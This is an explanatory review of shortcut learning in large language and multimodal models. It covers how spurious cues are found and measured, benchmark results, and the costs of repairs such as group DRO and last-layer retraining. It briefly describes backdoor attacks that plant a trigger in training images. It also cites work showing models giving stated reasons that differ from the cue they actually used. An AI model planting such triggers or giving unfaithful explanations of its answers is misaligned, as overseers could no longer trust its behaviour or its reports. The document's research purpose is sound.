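# Reducing Shortcut Reliance in Large Language and Multimodal Models at Acceptable Cost

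## What a shortcut is and what removing it means

A language model is a neural network that continues text. A large multimodal model (LMM) is a language model that also takes images, and sometimes sound or video, and answers in text; papers also call them MLLMs or LVLMs. Both learn from examples, and in almost any large set of examples, some features accompany the right answer without making it right. Such a feature is called a cue, and its statistical link to the answer in the data is a *spurious correlation*. If a model uses the cue to answer, it has a *shortcut*. This distinction between spurious correlations and shortcuts follows the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). *Robustification* is any change to data, training, weights or use that makes a model rely less on shortcuts.

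The term "shortcut" became common after *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) applied it to failures that different fields had called dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioner's face). The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In its toy example, a small network learned to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the training pictures equally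 well, so nothing in those pictures showed that shape was the intended rule.

*Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys the same problem in text models, mostly those with fewer than a billion parameters. The cues these models rely on include single words (for example, they take "never" as a sign of contradiction), overlap between two texts, the position of the answer in a passage, and writing style.

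### A case in text and a case in images

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". A model can get this pair right by answering "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. This shortcut gives the wrong answer for "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 examples in the widely used MNLI training set that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it. Even those 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise alone, and a model could get them right with a second shortcut ("not" means contradiction). BERT, a leading language model of the time, scored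 well on MNLI's own test set but got 0% of the subject-object swaps right, where guessing would have given 50%.

The image case comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). When asked to name the weather in a photograph of someone holding an umbrella in sunlight, a model may answer "rainy". To check whether cues like the umbrella caused such errors, the researchers wrote two descriptions of each scene, one with the cue and one without, both with the same correct answer, and generated ten images from each. They kept a case only if at least one of three models scored 30 points or more lower on the images with the cue.

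Such pairs approximate a *counterfactual edit*, a copy of an input in which only the cue changes and the right answer stays the same. The approximation is loose because freshly generated images also differ in small details. In the judge and lawyer example, an edit might replace "The lawyer called the judge" with "The attorney phoned the magistrate". This removes most of the word overlap, but the answer is still "no entailment".

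### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the group gap

A *group* is the set of examples that share one combination of answer and cue, such as toxic comments that mention a religion. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The *group gap* is the model's accuracy on examples where the cue points to the right answer minus its accuracy on examples where the cue points to a wrong one.

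Suppose a test contains 1,000 sentence pairs, all with complete word overlap. The premise implies the hypothesis in 900 of them, and the model gets 882 of these right (98%). The premise does not imply the hypothesis in the other 100, and the model gets 40 of these right (40%). Average accuracy is 92.2%, worst-group accuracy is 40%, and the group gap is 58 points. The average is high only because the test contains nine easy pairs for every hard one. With equal numbers of each, the same model would score 69%.

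Real results can be just as uneven. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. Gender is the cue, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. The classifier's accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% in its worst group.

### The aim, stated formally

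Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write *X(z)* for the input as it would have been had the cue taken the value *z*, with everything else fixed. A predictor *f* is counterfactually invariant to the cue if

*f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))* for all values *z* and *z′*.

A model that answers "entailment" to every input satisfies the invariance equation, so the prediction must also depend on the content that makes the answer right. Veitch and colleagues meet both requirements by looking for the invariant predictor with the lowest expected loss. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how the data arose, this predictor remains the best invariant one when the spurious correlation changes between training and use.

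A group gap of zero is a weaker result than invariance because the gap compares averages. A model could change its answer on many inputs when the cue changes, and the gap would still be zero if the errors cancelled out within each group.

### Why ordinary training falls short

Ordinary training picks the parameters *θ* that minimise the average loss over the training examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ). The formula contains no term for why an answer is right. In a dataset with two equally common answers and a cue that agrees with the right one nine times in ten, a model that uses only the cue lowers the average log-loss from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to 0.33. The remaining loss comes mostly from the exceptions, which a large network can memorise. The classifiers that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ordinary training got at least 99.9% of the training examples right in every group,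 including the rare ones, and their failures appeared only on new examples.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can still rely on a shortcut when the proper evidence settles the answer completely and the cue adds no information. In the paper's example, the answer *y* is +1 or −1 and the input is the list [*Bz*, *y*, *δ*], whose second entry is the answer itself. The cue *z* equals *y* in 90% of training examples, and the factor *B* = 10 makes it numerically large. The last part, *δ*, is 298 numbers of noise. A linear model could put all its weight on the second entry and never make a mistake. After training on 1,000 examples, the model got every training example right, but it got fewer than 40% right in a test set where the cue usually pointed to the wrong answer.

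This happens because gradient descent on this loss approaches the smallest weights that still put every training example on the right side by a fixed margin. Because the cue is ten times larger, a weight of 0.1 on it gives the same margin as a weight of 1 on the true feature. The model therefore relies on the cue and fits the 10% of examples where the cue is wrong through their own random noise, which is useless for any new example. Puli and colleagues prove the result for linear models and find the same pattern in neural networks.

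### How the models are built, and where shortcuts enter

Training a language model usually has three stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and it picks up whatever regularities that text contains. In *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, Song, Li and colleagues (2024) attribute a preference for frequent words, and for words that often occur together, to this stage. They cite a test in which GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers with at least 50% accuracy for the three most common shifts and below 3% for all the others. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, where the habits of the people who write the examples can introduce shortcuts. Du and colleagues suggest that crowd workers who had to write a sentence implied by a premise tended to delete words from the premise, which would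 produce the overlap cue that misled BERT. *Preference training* uses pairs of answers marked better and worse, either directly (direct preference optimization, or DPO) or through a reward model, a second network that learns to score answers. If the better answers happen to be longer, the model can learn to use length as a cue for quality.

It is unclear whether larger models are less prone to shortcuts. Du and colleagues report that the larger versions of BERT and its successor RoBERTa lose less accuracy on unfamiliar data. Song and colleagues, who study shortcuts that models pick up from examples in the prompt, find that larger models are often more prone to them. The two surveys cover different kinds of model and different ways of using them, so their findings do not directly contradict each other, but together they give no reason to rely on model size to fix the problem.

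An LMM adds image input to a language model. In the Qwen3-VL family, a vision encoder turns the image into vectors, a small "merger" network converts these into the language model's format, and the language model processes them alongside the words (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). LMM encoders often come from a contrastive image-text model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image and a caption match. Designs without a separate encoder exist, but *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) notes that most modern LMMs still build on one. Qwen3-VL's pretraining first trained only the merger, on 67 billion tokens, then the whole model, on roughly two trillion more. After pretraining, the model went through fine-tuning on long worked solutions, distillation (imitation of a stronger model) and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers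 and a reward signal scores them.

An LMM can inherit shortcuts from both its vision encoder and its language model. If waterbirds mostly appear over water in the captioned images, the encoder may represent the water as part of the bird. During joint training, the language model can answer many questions from what it has already learned, without using the image. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) reports average scores above 95% on ordinary questions after the images were replaced with noise. Training on such a dataset does little to make answers depend on the image. Fine-tuning on similar questions can strengthen this shortcut, and so can preference training if raters choose the more fluent answer without checking it against the image.

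### Adapters

Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory, so most repairs on a small budget use an adapter. The standard form is LoRA, from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix *W* frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

*W* + *BA*.

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*. The *rank*, *r*, is the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change *W*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. *B* starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as before. After training, *BA* can be added into *W*, so the model runs no slower than the original. Hu and colleagues cut training memory for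 the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

The *weight update*, ΔW, is the difference between the weights after fine-tuning and the weights before it. With LoRA, ΔW is *BA* times a constant scaling factor. The adapter changes how many parameters training can adjust, but it doesn't change the loss, so training still pushes the model toward any cue that lowers the loss.

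### When the cue is worth keeping

An umbrella is decent evidence of rain. If a photograph shows no sky, a person would use it too, and a model that had lost all connection between umbrellas and rain would do worse on such pictures. The model's error in the sunny scene is giving the umbrella more weight than better evidence. Counterfactual invariance rules out both uses of the cue, because it requires that the cue never affect the answer, even when there is no other evidence. Thoroughly removing a shortcut can therefore be expected to lower accuracy somewhat on *ordinary inputs*, meaning test inputs not chosen so that the cue points to the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues saw overall performance drop by about 14% when they fine-tuned one LMM against shortcuts.

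Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. Water behind a bird is a distraction when identifying the species but relevant when identifying the habitat. Veitch and colleagues give a harder case, predicting how many readers will find a product review helpful. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should perhaps not alter the prediction, but if enthusiastic reviewers also write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful, then part of the link between sentiment and helpfulness is genuine. They leave it to the analyst to decide whether to treat sentiment as spurious, which no formula can determine.

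The origin of a correlation affects what a repair can achieve. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* separates correlations that exist in the world, like waterbirds on water, from those created by sampling, like a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. A more representative sample would remove the signature's link to the answer, but waterbirds would still tend to appear on water.

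### Adversarial attack and social bias

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has added a small change, often invisible to people, computed to make a model fail. A shortcut makes a model fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. The two overlap because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the invisible changes often act on patterns that predict the answer in the training data. A backdoor attack resembles a shortcut even more closely, because the attacker deliberately creates one by adding a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and giving them all the same label.

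Social bias can overlap with shortcuts. A toxicity filter that flags any comment mentioning a religion relies on a shortcut and treats believers unfairly, so one repair may help with both. Veitch and colleagues show that for a cue such as sex or race, counterfactual invariance is the same condition as counterfactual fairness, an established definition of fairness. But the labels themselves can also be biased. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that learned to prefer men from past human decisions. They report that removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the names of women's colleges. If those past decisions were unfair, a model that reproduced them perfectly would have perfect worst-group accuracy measured against them and still discriminate.

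## Finding the shortcut and measuring how much a model relies on it

The work has three steps: list the cues that a model might be using, change each cue while keeping the right answer the same, and measure the group gap for the cues that affect the model's answers. The second step distinguishes a shortcut, which the model's answers depend on, from a cue that is only spuriously correlated with the right answer. This step is easy to skip because both kinds of cue predict the answer in the data.

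The choice of method depends on how much of the model and its data one can access. Editing inputs and measuring performance gaps between groups require only queries, so both work on a model behind an API. Searching the model's internal representations requires its weights. Counting cues requires the training data, which for most large models means the fine-tuning set, since outsiders seldom have the pretraining text.

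### Listing candidate cues

In text, the cheapest screen is a count, which needs labelled examples but no model. Take all the training examples that contain a token *t*, find the share *p*(*y* | *t*) that has each label *y*, and compute the conditional entropy

*H*(*Y* | *t*) = −Σ *p*(*y* | *t*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *t*).

The entropy of the label given a token measures, in bits, how uncertain the label remains when that token is present. With three equally common labels, it is 1.58 bits for a token that carries no information about the label and zero for a token that occurs with only one label. Tokens with unusually low values are candidate shortcuts.

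*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and the contradiction label in MNLI. If a third of the pairs without "never" are contradictions, then about 59% of the pairs with it are. If the other two labels split the rest evenly, the label entropy for pairs with "never" is 1.39 bits. So even a well-known cue lowers the entropy only modestly, while a token that occurs once in the dataset has an entropy of zero by chance. A usable entropy screen therefore needs a minimum token count and a check on fresh data.

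Single tokens also cannot express a cue such as word overlap, which is a relation between two sentences. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model read batches of training examples, without their labels, and write each pattern it finds as a short expression that a computer can evaluate as true or false for any input. They then run every expression on the labelled data and keep a pattern only if its association with a label is statistically significant in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

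Errors are another source of candidate shortcuts. One can give a strong model an image, the right label and the wrong label a classifier chose, and ask what in the image might have suggested the wrong one. MM-SpuBench, a benchmark for LMMs, started this way. GPT-4 listed up to five "core" attributes based on the right label and up to five "spurious" ones based on the wrong label, and GPT-4V sorted the cues into nine types, such as background and relative size. Yang and colleagues combined a similar review with human judgement and synthetic images to find the 124 correlations in SpuriVerse.

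For LMMs, a strong model can also propose cues from an object's name alone. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) starts with a target object, such as a fire hydrant, and a large set of images that contain it. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear alongside the target, then filters out parts of the target itself and things that are hard to detect, such as sunlight. OWLv2, an object detector that accepts any object name as a query, scores every image for each remaining cue. For each cue, *SpurLens* takes the 50 or 100 images with the highest scores and the same number with the lowest, and asks the LMM three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the target is there. The cue's gap is the share of "yes" answers on the high-scoring images minus the share on the low-scoring ones. A second run, on images without the target, measures false "yes" answers in the same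 way. *SpurLens* treats the cue with the largest gap as the most likely shortcut.

These methods all return cues in words. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) instead searches the model's internal representations, which can also catch cues that nobody would name, such as particular pixels. It needs the model's weights, class labels and a probe set of examples that the model did not train on, but no group labels. For each class, it collects examples that the model correctly assigns to that class and examples of other classes that the model wrongly assigns to it. Features that the two sets share are candidate shortcuts, because they lead to the same prediction whether or not it is right.

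To extract the shared part, they take the vector *v* that the model computes for each example just before its final layer, and project it onto a small space spanned by the columns of a matrix *A*:

*s* = *A*(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*v*.

Training adjusts *A* so that the final layer still makes the shared prediction from *s* alone, with a penalty that keeps *s* close to *v*. The researchers then retrain the final layer to predict well from *v* and badly from *s*. On the celebrity hair-colour task, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 83.4% and lowered average accuracy from 95.2% to 91.4%. The gain does not prove that *A* had captured the shortcut, because retraining also helped with a random *A* in a test on chest X-rays. The experiments cover image classifiers and BERT, and the method would need adapting for a model that writes free text.

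| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Labelled training text | Single tokens |
| Generated expressions (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Labelled training text and a language model | Patterns that a program can check |
| Review of errors | Labelled examples that a model got wrong, and a strong model | Guesses about what caused each error |
| SpurLens (Hosseini and colleagues) | Images labelled for the target, a language model, a detector, and queries | Named objects, ranked by gap |
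| ShortcutProbe (Zheng and colleagues) | Weights, class labels and held-out examples | Directions in the model's representations |

### Testing a cue with controlled edits

Ravuru and Srivastava test their candidates in two stages. They first look at real examples in which the cue is present but the label it suggests is wrong, and check whether the model predicts that label more often than it does without the cue. This needs no new data. For the cues that pass, GPT-4o writes counterfactual edits that remove the cue. The stored expression confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the right answer has not changed. The effect of the cue is the average of

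Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | edited input) − *p*(*y* | original input),

where *y* is the label that the cue suggests. A cue counts as a shortcut only if removing it clearly lowers this probability. Where an API returns text without probabilities, one can ask each question several times and use the share of answers instead.

Of ten candidates from MNLI, nine passed this test for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not rely on the contradiction cues that misled BERT. On sentiment classification, no candidate passed, and training against the rejected cues anyway brought no benefit, so choosing cues to train against from counts alone would have wasted effort.

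An edit can also add a cue. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), researchers planted a search-related marker in factual questions, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent, a model that can call tools such as web search. Adding the marker to maths problems, where searching is pointless, raised the paper's measure of search calls by 19.9 on one test set and 39.2 on another. A code-related marker planted in maths problems had much less effect, raising Python calls on factual questions by at most 3.8. Both markers were equally imbalanced in the data, so someone who only counted how often each appeared with each type of question would have judged them equally dangerous.

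### Group gaps in text models from 2023 and 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, built Shortcut Suite, which tests six shortcuts, mainly in natural language inference. In three, taken from McCoy and colleagues, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, copies a continuous stretch of the premise, or copies one of its complete grammatical units. For the other three, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues altered MNLI pairs by adding a truism with a negation ("and green is not red"), repeating a truism five times at different positions, or rewriting the premise in the style of the Bible.

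Eight models answered questions under four prompting strategies: a plain question, a question preceded by three solved examples, and each of these with an instruction to reason step by step (*chain of thought*). The suite measures accuracy, the model's stated confidence, how close its written explanation is in meaning to the input, and how free that explanation is from contradiction. A fifth metric averages the two explanation scores.

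The table gives results for three sizes of LLaMA2 on the grammatical-unit test. Each cell shows accuracy when the cue points to the right answer, accuracy when it points to the wrong one, and the group gap.

| Prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 60.6 / 25.4 / 35.2 | 95.9 / 0.8 / 95.1 | 77.8 / 34.9 / 42.9 |
| Solved examples | 55.9 / 33.1 / 22.8 | 92.4 / 12.1 / 80.3 | 99.6 / 1.6 / 98.0 |
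| Chain of thought, no examples | 63.4 / 34.1 / 29.3 | 53.9 / 41.7 / 12.2 | 72.0 / 25.3 / 46.7 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts, whether the prompt contains only the question or also includes solved examples. The gap grows steadily with model size when the prompt includes solved examples, but with only the question, the mid-sized model is by far the worst and the largest is close to the smallest.

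They also conclude that chain-of-thought prompts notably reduce reliance on shortcuts. With these prompts, GPT-4's accuracy on misleading pairs rose from 80% to 94% in the grammatical-unit test but fell from 73.5% to 61.3% in the continuous-stretch test. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2's mean accuracy over the two halves stayed at about 48%, slightly worse than guessing, even though the gap between them shrank from 95 points to 12. The model no longer favoured "entailment" but was no better at the task, so the gap means little unless the accuracy on each half is reported with it.

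### Group gaps in multimodal models

Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. For Qwen3.5-9B, a model from February 2026, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. On ImageNet photographs without the target, Qwen3.5 gave a false "yes" 18.8% of the time when the cue was present and 1.9% when it was absent.

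Such figures tend to be too high because the pipeline reports only the largest of many gaps for each object. With 50 images in each of the two groups compared and a true accuracy of 90% in both, chance alone gives a single gap a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and concluded that the signal is real, but they caution against using the gaps to rank models. Anyone who uses the method on one model should still measure the cue with the largest gap again on new images.

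They then tried to close the gap with five changes to the prompt: taking a majority vote over several wordings, asking the model to describe the image first, warning it about misleading backgrounds, listing suspected cues, and naming the strongest cue. None worked reliably, although some looked good on a single measure. Asking Qwen2-VL for a description first made it more likely to answer "no". This cut its false "yes" answers on images with the cue from 9.5% to 4.0%, but it also cut recognition of real objects without their usual cue from 91.9% to 82.3%, and the recognition gap doubled from 6.2 points to 12.9. The warning about backgrounds raised LLaVA's false "yes" answers from 12.5% to 24.6%. Naming the strongest cue, which takes knowledge of the test set that a user would not have, reduced Llama-3.2's recognition gap only from 10.4 points to 9.6.

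MM-SpuBench measures accuracy on multiple-choice questions that describe the object through misleading cues. Of the 2024 models, GPT-4V did best, scoring 80.9% overall, 84% when the cue was the background and 68% when it was relative size. Five open models with about seven billion parameters scored between 23% and 34%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. Telling the model the type of cue and asking it to reason raised Claude 3 Opus's accuracy from 77.2% to 81.7% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 58.1% to 47.9%.

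The hosted models also had to explain their choices so that the developers could see why they failed. But a model's stated reason may not be the feature it used. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) describes a known example in which the prompt mentions that a famous professor favours option C, and models tend to choose C and then justify it on other grounds. In the paper's own experiments with synthetic arithmetic, models skipped reasoning steps more often on problems that offered a shortcut. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's lists of spurious attributes, which are one model's account of another's mistakes. Explanations are therefore useful for finding candidates for the edit test but cannot replace it.

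### Where 2026 models stand

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, most language models recommend walking. The short distance is a misleading cue, because the car has to be there. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model that answers "drive" may have taken the car into account or may just favour the cautious option. To distinguish the two, they keep the short distance but change the errand so that it doesn't require the car. For example, someone buying a gift card at the car wash should walk.

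Let *p*_A be the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option when the hidden constraint applies, and *p*_R the rate when it does not. Selectivity is

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R.

A model that always answers "drive" gets every question of the usual kind right but has a selectivity of zero. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs, had five people judge each version, and asked ten models each question seven times.

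| Model | *p*_A | *p*_R | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best of these models almost never missed a constraint, but all ten applied absent constraints more often than the human raters did. Ordinary accuracy (*p*_A) does not show this and ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first, while paired scoring ranks it fourth. A prompt that had raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on one-sided questions by nine points slightly lowered its selectivity, and only one of twelve planned comparisons between prompts showed a benefit. This agrees with the prompting results for LMMs.

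Questions like the car-wash one remain hard. In a broader test, 14 models averaged 61.5% accuracy when something had to be physically present at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for other kinds of constraint. Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and recorded the probabilities that seven open-weight models gave to each answer. The preference for walking fell with distance in almost the same way for the car wash as for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car shifted the curve but barely changed its shape. GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

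Models from early 2026 thus still relied on shortcuts, and the strongest text models erred mostly by being too cautious. These studies do not cover models released since then.

### Ways the tests mislead

An edit often changes more than its author intends. When Li and colleagues audited 100 rewrites from their broader test, only four met the minimal-edit standard they later adopted, and the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. The problem is worse in images. Hirota (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, found that small changes to features other than gender substantially altered the measured gender bias, and warned that image generators, an obvious source of balanced test images, add their own biases.

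It helps to run a placebo edit, which changes something irrelevant by the same amount, and see whether the answer moves. Li and colleagues did this by adding a remark about the colour of a couch in place of one about its weight. Shortcut Suite offers a rough version of the same check. Adding truisms with a negation cut GPT-4's accuracy from 85.6% to 54.3%, but adding repeated truisms without one, such as "red is red", also cut it to 67.4%. The added text differed in length and position, so the two drops are not strictly comparable, but some of the first drop probably came from the strangeness of the added text rather than the negation.

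The grader can introduce errors too. When Li and colleagues told a judge model about the constraint, it marked nearly every correct answer as wrong in cases where the constraint did not apply.

A second weakness is that a model can pass every test of named cues and still rely on a cue nobody named. Hosseini and colleagues designed SpurLens to find strong cues reliably, not to find them all, and it discards cues that its detector would struggle to find. They report that GPT-4 and other language models propose largely the same cues. This makes the results reproducible, but it also means that asking a second model will add few new cues. Worst-group accuracy has the same limit, because it covers only the listed groups.

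Poor perception can look like a shortcut. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or darker than one on a street, so a model may miss it for reasons unrelated to the missing street. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore object that SpurLens measures correlation and not the causal effect of the cue. False "yes" answers are better evidence, since there is no hydrant to overlook. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the parts of the image that showed the target. On one dataset, Qwen2-VL still reported the target in 50.2% of images with the cue and 37.2% without it. The cue accounts for the difference of 13 percentage points. The other 37 points would be expected without it, perhaps because images with holes in them are unlike anything in training.

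Knowing which part of the model fails also helps. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the output of a vision encoder, without a language model, and found a recognition gap of about six points, similar to the gap for the full Qwen2-VL. If the encoder already mixes the object with its surroundings, a repair that changes only the language model is unlikely to be enough.

### Confident errors

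Looking for shortcuts among low-confidence answers can miss them, because models are often confident when they rely on a shortcut. In Shortcut Suite, models' stated confidence rarely fell below 60%, and it exceeded accuracy by more on the shortcut tests than on ordinary pairs. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied the problem under controlled conditions in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and tied surnames to those attributes with a strength ρ that ranged from 0, where a surname carried no information, to 1, where it determined the attribute. They trained language models on half of these people and tested them on the other half.

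As ρ rose, the models gave wrong answers that fitted the surname. Methods for detecting made-up answers from a model's uncertainty, attention or internal states grew steadily worse at identifying them. Training the models to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well at high ρ, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

A simplified mathematical model suggests why. Suppose the answer is +1 or −1, and that for some inputs the cue predicts it 99% of the time. The best average prediction for those inputs then has a magnitude of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a predictor that fits its training data perfectly and generalises will come close to this value on new inputs. A detector that flags predictions with magnitudes below some threshold under 0.98 will therefore miss these inputs.

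The test of existing models used factual questions and measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. For models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, both stated confidence and agreement among ten repeated answers rose with this overlap. In two open models, most detectors were barely better than chance where the overlap was greatest. Overlap is a rough proxy for spurious correlation, because true facts also bring names together, so the synthetic experiment is stronger evidence. Asking the same question ten times will not expose an error caused by a spurious correlation with a surname, because the surname is the same each time, but changing the surname might.

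## What each kind of repair costs

Five resources limit a repair. Training compute is used once, to change the model, while extra compute per query is used every time someone runs it. Data can mean group labels, counterfactual edits or pairs of ranked answers, all of which people or another model have to produce. Some repairs are possible only with access to the model's weights. Most repairs also require knowledge of the cue, which takes work to find.

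| Family of repair | Training compute | Extra compute per query | Data | Weights needed | Cue known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on balanced or edited examples | One run, plus tuning | None | Edited or newly collected examples | Yes | Yes |
| Reweighting during training (group DRO, Just Train Twice) | Several runs | None | Group labels, on all training examples or on a validation set | Yes | Yes |
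| Retraining the last layer | Minutes | None | A small set with balanced groups | Yes | Yes |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Several runs | None | Training data split by source | Yes | No, but its strength must differ between sources |
| Editing a finished weight update (GRASP, spectral truncation) | Little beyond the original fine-tuning | None | Depends on the method | Yes | Depends on the method |
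| Preference training | One or more runs | None | Pairs of ranked answers | Yes | Usually |
| Correction at the time of use (prompts, counterfactual averaging) | None | From a few tokens to several extra answers | Little or none | No | Usually |

A provider's fine-tuning service can stand in for the weights when a repair needs only ordinary training on new data.

Switching to a better model may be cheaper than any of these repairs. Du and colleagues report that, on the word-overlap test of McCoy and colleagues, RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning can beat a BERT of similar size trained with special objectives. The repaired BERT models scored below 70% there, and guessing gives 50%.

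### Four methods built for small classifiers

Much of the research on repairs used image classifiers and BERT on the same few tasks: telling waterbirds from landbirds, where the cue is the background; classifying hair colour, where it is gender; MNLI, where it is negation words; and detecting toxic comments, where it is mentions of a demographic group. In all of these tasks, the researchers knew the cue and could list the groups.

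*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

min over *θ* of max over *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the *n*_g training examples in group *g*. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, each group has a weight. After each example, the algorithm multiplies the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales the weights so that they sum to one, and scales the example's gradient by its group's weight. Groups with a high loss therefore get a growing say in the training. A pass through the data takes within 5% of the usual time.

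Group DRO alone achieved almost nothing on two of the paper's three tasks. Worst-group accuracy on hair colour stayed at 41.1%, because a network that has memorised its training set has almost no loss left to reduce in any group. Group DRO and ordinary training gave different results only when a heavy penalty on large network weights, or an early end to training, prevented memorisation. With the heavy penalty, group DRO reached 86.7% in the worst group, against 37.8% for ordinary training with the same penalty, but lost about two points of average accuracy. Fixed group weights did not match group DRO on MNLI, where sampling all groups equally often left worst-group accuracy at 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

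Group DRO needs a group label on every training example, which for the hair-colour task means labelling more than 160,000 photographs. How much work this takes depends on the cue. A short program can check 206,175 sentence pairs for the words "never" and "nobody", but a person or an object detector has to identify the background in each bird photograph.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid labelling the training set. They train a model in the ordinary way for a limited time and collect the set *E* of training examples that it gets wrong. They then train a second model to minimise

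λ Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) over *E* + Σ ℓ(*θ*; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) over all other examples,

with λ above 1. The method relies on the first model learning the shortcut early, so that its errors fall mostly on examples where the cue misleads. In the hair-colour data, the worst group made up 0.9% of the training set but 9.4% of *E*. On MNLI it made up 1.0% and 2.2%, and there the method gained less. Which examples land in *E* hardly matters as long as the mix of groups is right: when the researchers swapped each one for a random example from the same group in the bird task, worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points.

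The method still needs some group labels to choose λ and the length of the first run. When Liu and colleagues chose these settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy on the hair colour task fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, which is worse than ordinary training. The method doesn't need many labels, though. On the bird task, 119 labelled validation examples worked as well as the full validation set, but half that number did not.

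Last-layer retraining is far cheaper. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first train a classifier in the ordinary way. They then discard its final layer, keep everything below it frozen, and fit a new final layer *w* on a small set in which all groups are equally large:

min over *w* of (1/*m*) Σ ℓ(*w* · *φ*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + λ‖*w*‖₁,

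where *φ*(*x*) is the list of features that the frozen network computes, *m* is the size of the balanced set, and the penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. This is logistic regression with one setting to tune. Once the features of 1.2 million images are stored, it runs in minutes on one GPU.

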